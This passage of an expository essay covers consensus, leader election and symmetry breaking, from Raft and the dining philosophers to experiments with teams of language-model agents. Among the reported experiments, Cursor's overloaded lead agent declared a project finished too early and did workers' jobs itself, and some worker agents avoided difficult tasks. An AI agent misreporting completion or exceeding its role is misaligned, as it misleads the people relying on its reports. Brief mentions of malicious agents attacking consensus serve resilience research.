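Aspnes describes three other ways around the theorem. The first is to assume a limit on message delays. Consensus then becomes possible, even if the processes do not know the limit or it applies only after some unknown time.

The second is a failure detector, a mechanism that reports which processes have crashed. It can be as simple as a timeout, and some detectors are useful even though they make mistakes. The processes can elect a coordinator and replace it when the detector reports that it has crashed, so they don't wait for it forever. *Failure Detection and Randomization* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2003) combines a detector with coin flips. Its algorithm is certain to finish if the detector is accurate, and otherwise finishes with probability one. When nothing fails and the detector makes no mistakes, the algorithm takes two rounds.

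The third is shared memory with a stronger operation than reading and writing. For instance, a process might read a memory cell and fill it if it is empty, in one indivisible step. The first process to do so sets the answer, and the others read it. This works however many processes crash, as long as the memory survives.

Many practical systems rely on timeouts, including Raft, a protocol that keeps identical logs on a group of servers. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft's design, in which a leader sends regular heartbeat signals to the other servers. A server that receives no heartbeat within a set time treats the leader as failed and requests votes from the others. Each server votes at most once per election term, and a candidate needs a majority, so a term never has two leaders. But if several servers time out together, they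 can split the vote. If their timeouts are equal, they may all retry at the same moment and split the vote again, which is a livelock.

Each Raft server therefore draws its timeout at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so one server usually times out well before the others. Ongaro and Ousterhout tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server group under conditions that encouraged split votes. With identical timeouts, replacing the leader consistently took more than 10 seconds. When the timeouts varied by 5 milliseconds, the median replacement time fell to 287 milliseconds. When they varied by 50 milliseconds, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

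Ongaro and Ousterhout first planned to use the servers' names to elect a leader. Each server would have a fixed rank, and a candidate would give way to any candidate of higher rank. But a lower-ranked server also had to step in if a higher-ranked one failed. Because it couldn't reliably tell a failed server from a slow one, it could step in too soon and disrupt an election that was about to succeed. After several repairs, each of which exposed new special cases, they switched to random timeouts because these were easier to understand.

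An unlucky draw or a slow network can delay Raft's election of a leader, but cannot compromise safety by producing conflicting logs. Raft does not contradict the theorem, because it might never establish a stable leader if messages took longer to arrive than servers typically stay up.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The theorem assumes deterministic processes and unlimited delays, but teams of language models usually sample randomly and run on software that can set timeouts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that such teams still resemble distributed systems, because the agents work at the same time, see only part of the situation, communicate by messages and sometimes fail. It also notes that the teams differ from these systems because their messages are in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and because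 an agent may fail by being wrong instead of by stopping.

One study measured delays in teams of up to five agents working on programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. When each agent had fixed tasks, the slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds later than average. With a timeout of a few minutes, agents would rarely mistake delays like these for a crash. But they could still mistake a slow agent for a crashed one, and that agent may come back and act on an old plan.

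*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. All the agents in a group ran the same model, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Each agent had a name, a random starting number and no stake in the result. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents had the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

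Of the 600 runs that Berdoz and colleagues did without malicious agents, only 41.6% succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones, the success rate fell further. The honest agents usually reached no agreement, and seldom settled on a bad answer.

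The theorem does not apply to these stalls, because the network was synchronous, with every message arriving in the round it was sent, and no agent crashed or cheated in the 600 runs. A program could have solved the task after one exchange by having every agent take the lowest starting number. The prompt gave the agents a goal and an instruction to look at what most agents were proposing, but no such rule. That instruction helps little in the first round, when the numbers are usually all different. The experiment shows that these models often fail to settle on a convention of their own, even when an easy one is available. Both models are small, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

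Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried adding such a rule from outside. They used 15 honest agents and a varying number of malicious ones, all running the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B, again on a synchronous network. In theory, a suitable algorithm can reach agreement with up to seven malicious agents, but the prompted agents often failed with far fewer. With six malicious agents, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

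The remedy was a classical filter. If there may be f malicious agents, ordinary code removes the f highest and f lowest numbers before an honest agent sees the list. This raised the success rate to about 100%. Even with no malicious agents, all ten runs succeeded with f set to 6, compared with six of ten without the filter. However, the malicious agents were told to push toward the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the range of the honest agents' numbers might get past it.

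They also varied the sampling temperature. With two malicious agents and no filter, eight of ten runs succeeded at 0.3, one at 0.5 and none at 0.7. These samples are small, and there was no such trend without malicious agents. Still, nothing in these results suggests that sampling helps agents agree the way Ben-Or's coin does. A process in that protocol flips its coin only when it has seen no proposal, whereas sampling can move an agent off a number that the group has nearly agreed on.

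Newer models did better in a different test. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave separate facts about a workplace to agents running on three versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5, and asked them to estimate how many workers it needed. After ten rounds in which four agents shared their estimates and explanations, 220 of 240 groups had a correct median and were within one worker of each other on every figure. When the agents shared only numbers, 8 of 240 groups did. Nobody had asked the agents to agree, but they knew that the median would be the group's decision.

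Gao also removed agents partway through. When a member that had been explaining its estimates left without notice, 41 of 48 groups still succeeded, compared with 43 of 48 when nobody left. The departures could not cause an endless wait because a coordinator scheduled the rounds. An overseer who has only the messages may find it hard to tell whether a silent agent has crashed, is running slowly or has nothing to add.

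Agreement among language models can also be temporary. In a harder task in Gao's study, 37 of the 193 groups that shared explanations and reached a correct median later lost it at least once. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) argues that agents keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning, so a system needs to distinguish stable agreement from a passing coincidence. Classical protocols avoid this problem by making each decision final. The software around the agents can do the same if it counts the votes on the release, records the first valid decision and rejects later changes.

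## The case for names, fixed orders and assigned roles

Angluin's theorem and the impossibility result for the dining philosophers both assume nameless agents, but software agents can usually be given names. A program that launches ten copies of an agent can number them by adding a line to each copy's prompt.

Once the two copies in the web-shop example have numbers, copy 1 can always take the login page and copy 2 the payment page, so they choose different pages on the first attempt. An overseer can also check the log against this rule. If copy 1 tested the payment page, something went wrong, whereas under coin flips the same entry could be a normal result. On this view, when a team has to randomize, it is usually because somebody forgot to number its members.

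### How the devices work

The simplest way to use names is to choose the processor with the highest one as leader. In a ring, each processor sends its number clockwise, then passes on any number higher than its own and discards any lower one. Only the highest number gets all the way around, so the processor that receives its own number becomes the leader. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 5, processor 7 discards the 3 and later the 5, while the others pass on the 7.

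When numbered processors in a ring of n move in step, they always elect a leader in n rounds. Unlike nameless processors that flip coins, they don't need to know anything about n. But their numbers must all differ, because if two processors are both number 7, each receives the other's 7 and concludes that it is the leader.

Names alone do not prevent deadlock among agents that need several things at once. Five named philosophers who all lift their left forks still wait forever. Dijkstra solved this by numbering the forks and having every philosopher lift the lower-numbered one first. With forks 1 to 5 in order around the table, the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 starts with fork 1, so he reaches in the opposite direction from the others.

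This order makes a circular wait impossible. Suppose Plato is waiting for fork 3. He lifts forks in increasing order, so all the forks he holds have lower numbers. Whoever holds fork 3 can only be waiting for a higher fork, say 4, and whoever holds that one can only be waiting for a higher one still. Because the numbers keep rising, the chain can never lead back to a fork that Plato holds. It has to end with somebody who is not waiting and who will eat and put the forks down. The argument works for any number of agents and resources in any arrangement, including the crowded tables where Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm fails.

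But the order can waste time. If all five philosophers get hungry together, the first four may each lift a fork while the fifth waits for fork 1. The fourth then takes fork 5 and eats, the third waits for the fourth to finish, and so on. They eat one after another, although there are enough forks for two to eat at once. Agents also need to know in advance what they will use. If agents must lock files in alphabetical order, an agent that has locked "payment" and then finds that it needs "login" must release "payment" and start again. A designer can put the order into the agents' prompts or, more safely, have the software refuse any request that breaks it.

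Turn-taking avoids conflicts by letting only one numbered agent act at a time. Two agents that take turns need eight steps to finish eight one-step tasks, the same as a single agent. If they split the tasks instead, they need four. If an agent crashes during its turn, the others wait until a timeout lets them skip it.

A lock is a record that an agent has claimed a task or a file, and the software grants it to one agent at a time. This works even if the agents are identical, because the software handles their requests in some order, which breaks the symmetry. An overseer cannot predict who will get the lock, but can check the record afterward. A planner, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, breaks the symmetry by dividing the work and sending each worker a different instruction.

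### Parallel coding agents in 2026

Developers who ran many coding agents on one project in 2026 used several of these devices. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

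The team had no planner. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version-control system that combined their work, forced the second to choose another. Git also kept a history of the claims, so a reader can see which tasks the agents claimed and when.

This arrangement worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. It stalled when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, because that was a single task rather than a list that locks could divide. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

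Carlini's fix did use a random split. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the test program could narrow it down by switching some of them to GCC. Because the split was random, different agents found different bugs. For example, if each agent's share were a random tenth of the files, a bug confined to one file would affect 1.6 of the 16 agents on average instead of all of them.

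Numbered agents could have divided the files without randomness, with each taking every sixteenth file. Carlini does not compare the two methods. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. A fixed division would have missed such a failure if the two files were in different agents' shares, whereas repeated random splits would eventually put them in the same share. Even with random splits, Carlini needed another debugging technique to find these pairs.

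A quicker test option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each agent, so the team could cover the whole test suite while each agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. A seed computed from each agent's name would have this effect.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, also started with locks but gave them up. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal status chose their own tasks through a shared file and had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

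Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went a long time without progress. The remaining problem was more about responsibility than collisions, and neither locks nor random choices would have made any agent take on the difficult tasks.

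Locks can also leave much of the duplication in place. *Before the Pull Request* (2026), a summary of an experiment by Dipankar Sarkar, reports that the rate of duplicate work among 32 coding agents was 78% without coordination, 64% with locks, and zero when the agents also shared a record of finished tasks. A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent releases it, another that does not know the task is finished can repeat it. Conflicting edits fell from 410 to 138 with locks, and to 48 when the shared record was added.

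Cursor's solution was to assign roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems, and hundreds of workers could then change the same code with few conflicts.

Cursor took several attempts to find the right hierarchy, which Lin describes in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*. One version had a single lead agent that planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early. An agent that checked and merged all changes became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. In the final design, a main planner could hand part of the project to a subplanner, which could divide its part further. The system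 made about 1,000 commits (recorded sets of changes) per hour at its peak. Lin reports no random split of the work in either account.

Planners can have the same problem as the agents they direct. In a later and much faster system, Cursor found that two planners who were unaware of each other would implement the same concept in different parts of the code. It told planners to make design decisions themselves and to divide the work so that no two agents had to settle the same question. The planners also recorded their decisions in shared documents.

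Cursor compared this system with its predecessor by having both rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. In the runs with the model Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts and the new one fewer than 1,000, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. But the new system also had its own version-control software and a neutral agent for resolving conflicts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clearer responsibilities.

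### Roles that agents work out for themselves

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) describes agents that divide work without a planner. They work out who does what from public labels, such as Leader and Follower, and from the surroundings they all see.

The prompt gives each agent three steps. The agent first judges whether the labels already divide the work, as Chef and Assistant may do in a kitchen. It then judges whether each target needs all the agents at once, exactly one agent, or several agents in sequence. Finally, it sorts the targets in a way the other agents can reconstruct, such as alphabetically or as listed. All the agents go to the first target that needs everybody. They divide the targets that need one agent each. For example, the Leader takes the first and the Follower takes the second.

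Yuan and colleagues tested this on a task in which two agents must clear eight targets within ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, the targets are balls. If both agents reach for a light ball, neither gets it, but they must lift a heavy ball together. The table gives the percentage of 150 runs in which agents with these instructions cleared all eight targets.

| Labels | Light balls, temperature 0 | Light balls, temperature 1 | Heavy balls, temperature 0 | Four of each, temperature 0 |
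|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 11.3 | 100 | 8.0 |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Leader and Follower | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |

The instructions barely helped with light balls unless the agents had different labels. Labels alone were no better. At temperature 0, agents told only that they were Leader and Follower never cleared the light balls. Sampling was a poor substitute for a label. It helped the agents called A0 and A1, but it raised the Leader and Follower's share of wasted steps with light balls from 9.3% at temperature 0 to 15.1% at temperature 1.

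Agents can also choose different targets because they see different things, but this happens even when they need to choose the same one. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse, the success rate of agents that chose the most useful action rose from 40.7% to 94.7% on light balls. On heavy balls it fell from 96.7% to zero, because each agent went to the top of its own list. Agents with the *Theory of Scene* instructions often sorted the names alphabetically instead. They succeeded in 99.3% of runs with light balls and 93.3% with heavy ones, but only 83.3% when the table held both.

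These experiments used small open models with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger models. If all the balls were light, a short program could divide the targets among numbered agents without error. A language model is useful for judging which targets to share and which to divide, but it can make mistakes. In another test, five agents repeatedly harvested from a shared pool that could recover only if they left half of it. They usually divided the safe half among themselves, but eventually they divided the whole pool in a single round and destroyed it. In one scenario, this had happened in half the runs by round 12.

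### Who issues the names, and what happens if the planner fails

A single program that launches a team can name every agent, but naming is a problem for a fully decentralized team. If agents launch further agents, each can number its own helpers, so that agent 2's third helper is 2.3 and no two agents share a name. Agents can also draw long random identifiers, which requires randomness only once, at the start.

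Naming mistakes are still possible. If an operator restores agent 2 from a backup while the original is still running, two agents will share a name and may be as symmetric as before. A fixed rule is also predictable, so anyone who wants the customers' card details knows that agent 2 will be testing the payment page.

A central planner can fail by making bad decisions or by crashing. Cursor's lead agent made bad decisions when it was overloaded, and dividing the planning among subplanners addresses this by limiting how much each has to do. If the planner crashes, the surviving agents need a way to choose a replacement, and Raft uses random timeouts for this. A program that supervises the whole team can instead restart the planner from saved files, but the team then depends on that program.

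### Agents from different developers

A numbering scheme works only among agents that follow it, and agents from different developers may not share one. In 2024, a video showed two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites this example and studies how well independently developed agents cooperate without agreeing on anything beforehand.

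They used small games, including one called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, but nobody has told the players what the light means. She can also remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but takes away 5 points, so they finish with 5. Either player can instead end the game for a reward of one point or less. The players can score 10 if they share a code for the light. Otherwise, removing the wall is the best choice.

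Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote programs that could play both roles. When the same program played Alice and Bob, the average score was 9.75 points. When Alice's program came from one model and Bob's from another, the average was −0.51, far below the 5 points available by playing safe. Some programs used "light on" for the cat because both came first in their pairs. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they used "light off" for the cat. Alphabetical order is no safer, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

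Using the same model for both halves did not reliably help. Pairings of halves from separate programs by the same model averaged 2.41, and those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5, though each model had only three such pairings. When GPT-5.2 played the game directly as Alice, without writing a program, it removed the wall in about 75% of trials. This fell to about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, apparently because it expected the copy to share its idea of the natural code.

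Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Under their handwritten version, agents must reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. Agents test for this by asking whether an equivalent code could replace the one in use, and whether two symmetric players could swap roles. With this text, programs from different models averaged 4.46 points in Cat & Dog. Four models that played directly, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored exactly 5 in every pairing, over five games each.

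Without the text, newer models did not reliably find the safe option. As Alice, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort, but did in 74% of trials at high effort.

The definition works less well when the agents need an arbitrary convention. In a ten-round game where players could develop a code, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the text. With it, the model took the safe option every time and scored 50. In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to go first. The text raised Grok's average from −150 to −16 because the bridge no longer collapsed, but the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%. The agents often deadlocked, each waiting for the other to step on.

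To find a better text, Hayler and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the definition and keep the versions that scored well. The resulting text tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten text and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast when the model played directly. When models wrote programs to play for them, the new text brought modest gains in pairings of different models. It brought no gains when the same model wrote both programs separately, except for the model used to develop the text.

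*Theory of Scene* takes nearly the opposite approach, because "the Leader takes the first ball" is a role assignment that the players could swap. Yuan and colleagues' agents cleared the light balls in 57.3% of runs with the handwritten definition, compared with 99.3% with their own instructions at the same temperature. A shared text could permit such rules if it also specified which one to use. If two cars traveling in opposite directions reach a narrow passage on a north–south road, "the northbound car goes first" would be enough, provided both developers had adopted it.

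## The case for shared random numbers over private coin flips

Somebody has to issue names and fixed rules. Identical agents with no such authority have to choose at random. Each agent can flip a private coin and act on the result, or each can draw a number, show it to the others and act on how the numbers compare. Showing the numbers takes one message per agent but makes random choice far more reliable.

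Suppose n nameless agents face n tasks that need one agent each. If every agent picks a task at random, there are n^n equally likely outcomes, and in n! of them the agents all pick different tasks. The probability of success is therefore n!/n^n, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.22 for three and 0.04 for five. If all the agents pick again after each failure, two agents need an average of two attempts, three need 4.5, five need 26 and ten need about 2,800.

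These figures assume that a single collision ruins the whole attempt. If the agents can see which tasks have exactly one taker, those takers can keep their tasks while the rest draw again from the remaining tasks. Three agents then need 2.6 attempts on average, and five need 3.5. So private coin flips take many attempts mainly when agents get little feedback or when nothing counts until every task has its own agent.

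### Equilibria of the two-task game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The two-task game has three. In two of them, one copy always takes the login page and the other always takes the payment page. The third is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random, here by each flipping a fair coin. Neither copy can do better by changing only its own strategy, because any choice succeeds half the time when the other copy is flipping a fair coin.

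*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies the same game with two self-driving taxis, where one group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. It proves a general result about teams whose members all receive the same payoff. If interchangeable members all use the same strategy, and no small change they make together would raise the payoff, then no member can raise it alone, even with a large change.

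The proof is by contradiction. If one member could gain by switching to some action, all the members could shift a tiny probability, say one in a million, toward that action. When this shift changes what anyone does, it nearly always changes the action of just one member, which raises the payoff on average. The small joint change would therefore raise the payoff, contrary to the assumption that no such change can.

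This makes the coin-flipping strategy stable, but it can also keep a learning algorithm from improving. If training has taught both taxis to flip fair coins, retraining only one of them cannot raise the success rate above 50%, but retraining both can. If one taxi drives home with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, they separate 52% of the time, and moving the two probabilities further apart can raise this to 100%. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate games, small changes of this kind help exactly when the best shared strategy is random. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared strategy they found was random in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

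*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced a solution that gives neither player a permanent role. In this solution, now called a correlated equilibrium, a device makes a random draw and sends each player an instruction, and no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. For the two copies, the device could flip one coin to assign the pages. They would then test different pages every time, and each would test each page half the time. Neither copy would gain by disobeying, because that would cause a collision.

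*Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) compares three kinds of equilibrium for two radios that share one channel. Suppose a radio earns 1 if it transmits alone and 0 if it stays silent, and each loses 1 if both transmit. If one radio always transmits and the other never does, the channel is always in use, but one radio earns everything. If each flips its own fair coin to decide whether to transmit, the result is fair, but each earns 0 on average. If a shared fair coin decides whose turn it is, each earns 1/2 on average.

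The whole draw can be public when the players share a goal, but some secrecy can help when their goals partly conflict. *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a retrospective on Aumann's 1974 paper, discusses an example of his in which secrecy helps. If both players yield, each gets 6. If only one insists, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they get 0. Each player also has a third action, which the randomizing device never recommends. The best Nash equilibrium gives each player about 4.67.

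A device can do better by choosing among three outcomes with equal probability (both players yield, only the first insists, or only the second insists) and telling each player only its own part. Each player then gets 5 on average. A player told to yield does not know what the other will do, and expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from insisting, so it yields. If the draw were public, a player who saw that both were supposed to yield would insist. In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, most people followed a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why.

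Cigler and Faltings show that identical agents can coordinate using a signal that is the same for everyone, such as a shared clock or the decimal part of a stock price. They don't need a device that sends each agent a different instruction, which would be much like a planner. For every value of the signal, each agent starts with a randomly chosen channel. When agents collide, each gives up that channel for that signal value with some fixed probability. An agent without a channel watches one at random and can claim it if it is free. These private random choices settle who gets each channel at each signal value, and after that the agents just follow the signal.

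The agents reach such an arrangement in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of agents and channels. The arrangement becomes fairer as the signal takes more values. With two agents, one channel and ten signal values, the chance that one agent ends up with the channel for all ten values is 1 in 512. According to Cigler and Faltings, other researchers implemented the method in a real wireless network and got two to three times the throughput of random-access methods such as ALOHA, in which about 37% of transmissions succeed. The method assumes that the agents cooperate, because a stubborn agent could keep transmitting until the others gave up.

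### Sorting random numbers

Agents that can broadcast do not need a learning period. They can follow these steps:

1. Draw k random bits and broadcast them as a number.
2. Sort all the numbers.
3. Take the first task if your number is the highest, the second task if it is the second highest, and so on.

The agents must also list the tasks in the same order. Patil and colleagues credit this protocol to a 2005 journal paper by John Case and others. *On Learning to Coordinate* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2003), an earlier version of that paper, proves that even a bounded number of random bits makes algorithms for learning to coordinate more powerful than deterministic ones.

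The protocol fails only if two agents draw the same number. If n agents each draw a k-bit number, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^k, so the probability of any tie is at most n(n − 1)/2^(k+1). For 1,000 agents, this is about 1 in 8,600 with 32 bits each and about 1 in 37 trillion with 64 bits. The agents can see a tie in the list and draw again.

Patil and colleagues prove that no other use of the same bits does better than sorting. Two agents with the same program and the same bits do the same thing, so every protocol fails after a tie, while sorting succeeds whenever there is none. With one bit each, two agents choose different tasks half the time, as they do with private coins. With two bits each, they do so three-quarters of the time. Every additional broadcast bit helps, but adding sides to a private coin does not, because there are still only two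 tasks to choose from.

Emmons and colleagues give an example in which private coins are not worth using. Ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time, so they do better by all choosing a. If they could broadcast random numbers, the robot with the highest could choose b and the rest c, and they would earn the larger reward almost every time.

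The ring election of Itai and Rodeh also improves when processors use more of the information in draws they can all observe. In the version described earlier, they only count the pebbles that pass. If they also record when each pebble passes, every processor can work out the pattern that each of the others sees. If all the patterns differ, the processor whose pattern comes first in a fixed order becomes the leader. Otherwise, they draw again. For large rings, recording the times reduces the average number of phases from 2.44 to 1.58, with an average of one pebble per phase.

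Random bits are easy to generate on a server but may be scarce on a tiny sensor. In *What Is the Minimum Number of Random Bits Required for Computability*, Kowalski, Krysta and Kutten (2025) asked how few are enough to elect a leader. Usually, each of the n processors draws a random identifier, using a number of bits proportional to log n, and the rest of the election is deterministic. They prove that one bit per processor is sometimes necessary and is enough to succeed with high probability, although their algorithm for general networks is impractically slow. When every processor is linked to every other, a much simpler method needs only about two bits per processor. Every candidate draws a bit, the larger of the two groups drops out, and the remaining candidates repeat this until one is left.

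### Separate sources and common numbers

Broadcasting breaks symmetry only if the agents' numbers come from separate sources. In Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, nameless agents write everything on a common board, and some may share a source of randomness. They can elect a leader if and only if at least one agent has a source to itself. If three of four agents start their random number generators from the same seed, the fourth can become the leader, but the other three will keep making the same choices and cannot divide the remaining tasks among themselves.

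Agents that exchange messages over separate links can sometimes do better. Fraigniaud and colleagues group the agents by their source of randomness and show that they can always elect a leader if the group sizes have no common divisor greater than 1. Suppose two agents use one source and three use another. Two agents from the larger group can pair off with the smaller group and drop out, which leaves one agent in the larger group to become the leader. With groups of two and four, some ways of numbering the links prevent the agents from ever electing a leader.

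Such duplication happens in practice. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same keys for SSH, a system for logging in to computers remotely. A developer who starts many agents from one saved snapshot could cause the same problem by copying the state of the random number generator.

Agents that need to make the same choice can benefit from a shared random number, as in the consensus protocols with a common coin. *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, an online essay, proves that when two players have the same goal but see slightly different versions of the payoffs, a random number visible to both can guarantee them a good result, while private randomness cannot.

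For example, suppose two agents must test the same page, and each chooses the login page if it estimates that page's share of the total risk at more than 0.5. If their estimates are 0.499 and 0.501, they choose different pages. A shared cutoff drawn at random between 0.45 and 0.55 would fall between their estimates only 2% of the time, and the agents would pick the less risky page only when the two pages' risks were nearly equal. This helps most if an adversary can steer the estimates toward a known cutoff. Otherwise, estimates this close to a fixed cutoff may be rare enough to ignore.

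### A learning system built on random ranks

Patil and colleagues built the broadcast into a neural network they call Diamond Attention. Attention determines how much weight a network gives to each part of its input. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and shares it with the team. A mask then sets each agent's attention scores for teammates with lower numbers to negative infinity, which gives those teammates zero weight.

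Every agent sees all the tasks. If three agents draw 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the agent with 0.7 sees no teammates and chooses based on the tasks alone. The agent with 0.5 sees the first agent, and the agent with 0.3 sees both. The agents run the same network on different inputs, so they can learn to act differently. The ranking changes with every draw, so no agent has a permanent role.

The first test used the XOR game and a version with three agents and three actions, in which the team scores only if all three agents choose different actions. The table gives success rates when the agents sample their actions from the probabilities the network computes.

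| Method | Two agents | Three agents | Trained with two agents, tested with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Attention | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MAT (fixed agent order) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Six other methods | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention without the mask | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention with dropout instead of the mask | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network, so the last row tests whether unstructured noise is enough. Dropout did no better than random guessing. When the agents always took their most probable action, every method in the last three rows scored zero.

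In the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), agents choose one after another in a fixed order, each taking the earlier choices into account. MAT succeeded as often as Diamond Attention, so these results give no reason to randomize where a fixed order is available. Patil and colleagues do not claim to coordinate better in that case, but they object that somebody has to set MAT's order and that a team of n agents needs n rounds of computation for each decision.

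Diamond Attention learned less than its perfect scores suggest. After training with two agents and three actions, it failed every time with three agents, which is worse than guessing. This is possibly because two agents never occupy a third rank, so the network could not have learned what an agent in that position should do. With five agents, training did not converge, even when Patil and colleagues added intermediate rewards. Random play succeeds only 4% of the time with five agents, so a learning algorithm has few successes to learn from. A short program that sorts five numbers avoids both problems because it needs no training.

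In richer environments, the method adapted better to new team sizes. A network trained with four agents worked for teams of two to eight in tasks where the agents had to spread out over landmarks or collect food. But in the food task, the version without the mask did about as well, because food that reappeared in random places already gave the agents different views.

Patil and colleagues trained teams of five units in a lightweight version of combat from the video game StarCraft, then tested them, without further training, in a battle with eight units on each side. Diamond Attention won 49.7% of these battles. It won none without the mask and none with dropout. MAT and most of the rival methods could not play the larger battle because they were built for a fixed number of possible actions.

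Patil and colleagues conclude that the structure of the random ranking made the difference, since plain noise did not help. However, the units differed in type and position, so they were already asymmetric. Neither comparison used the same mask with a fixed ranking, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the random draws from the effect of having any ranking. The mask also lowered the win rate in the kind of battle used for training, where Diamond Attention won 83.2% while the versions without the mask and all four rivals won 100%.

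The method also requires every agent to receive every number at every step. If three agents draw 9, 5 and 2, but the 9 never reaches the third agent, that agent sees only 5 and 2, ranks itself second, and takes the same task as the agent that drew 5. Without a reliable broadcast, the agents must first agree on the list, which brings back the consensus problem. An agent could also wait to see the other numbers and then announce a higher one, so agents that do not trust each other need proof that the others drew honestly.

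### Language models with and without a draw

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well copies of a language model coordinate without a shared signal. It tested 13 models in two-player games with two to ten actions. Each copy knew that its counterpart ran the same model, and both chose at once. The score was −1 for the worst joint outcome, 0 for the benchmark Nash equilibrium and 1 for the best joint outcome. In games where both players gain by choosing different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5, meaning they chose the same action much more often than players who randomize.

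Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all types of game. In the plain two-task game, copies with identical prompts and independent sampling could not do this, because they choose different tasks at most half the time. To do better, they need different inputs, such as being labeled Player 1 and Player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' collisions to the lack of any signal or player number, but do not explain how the commercial models avoided them.

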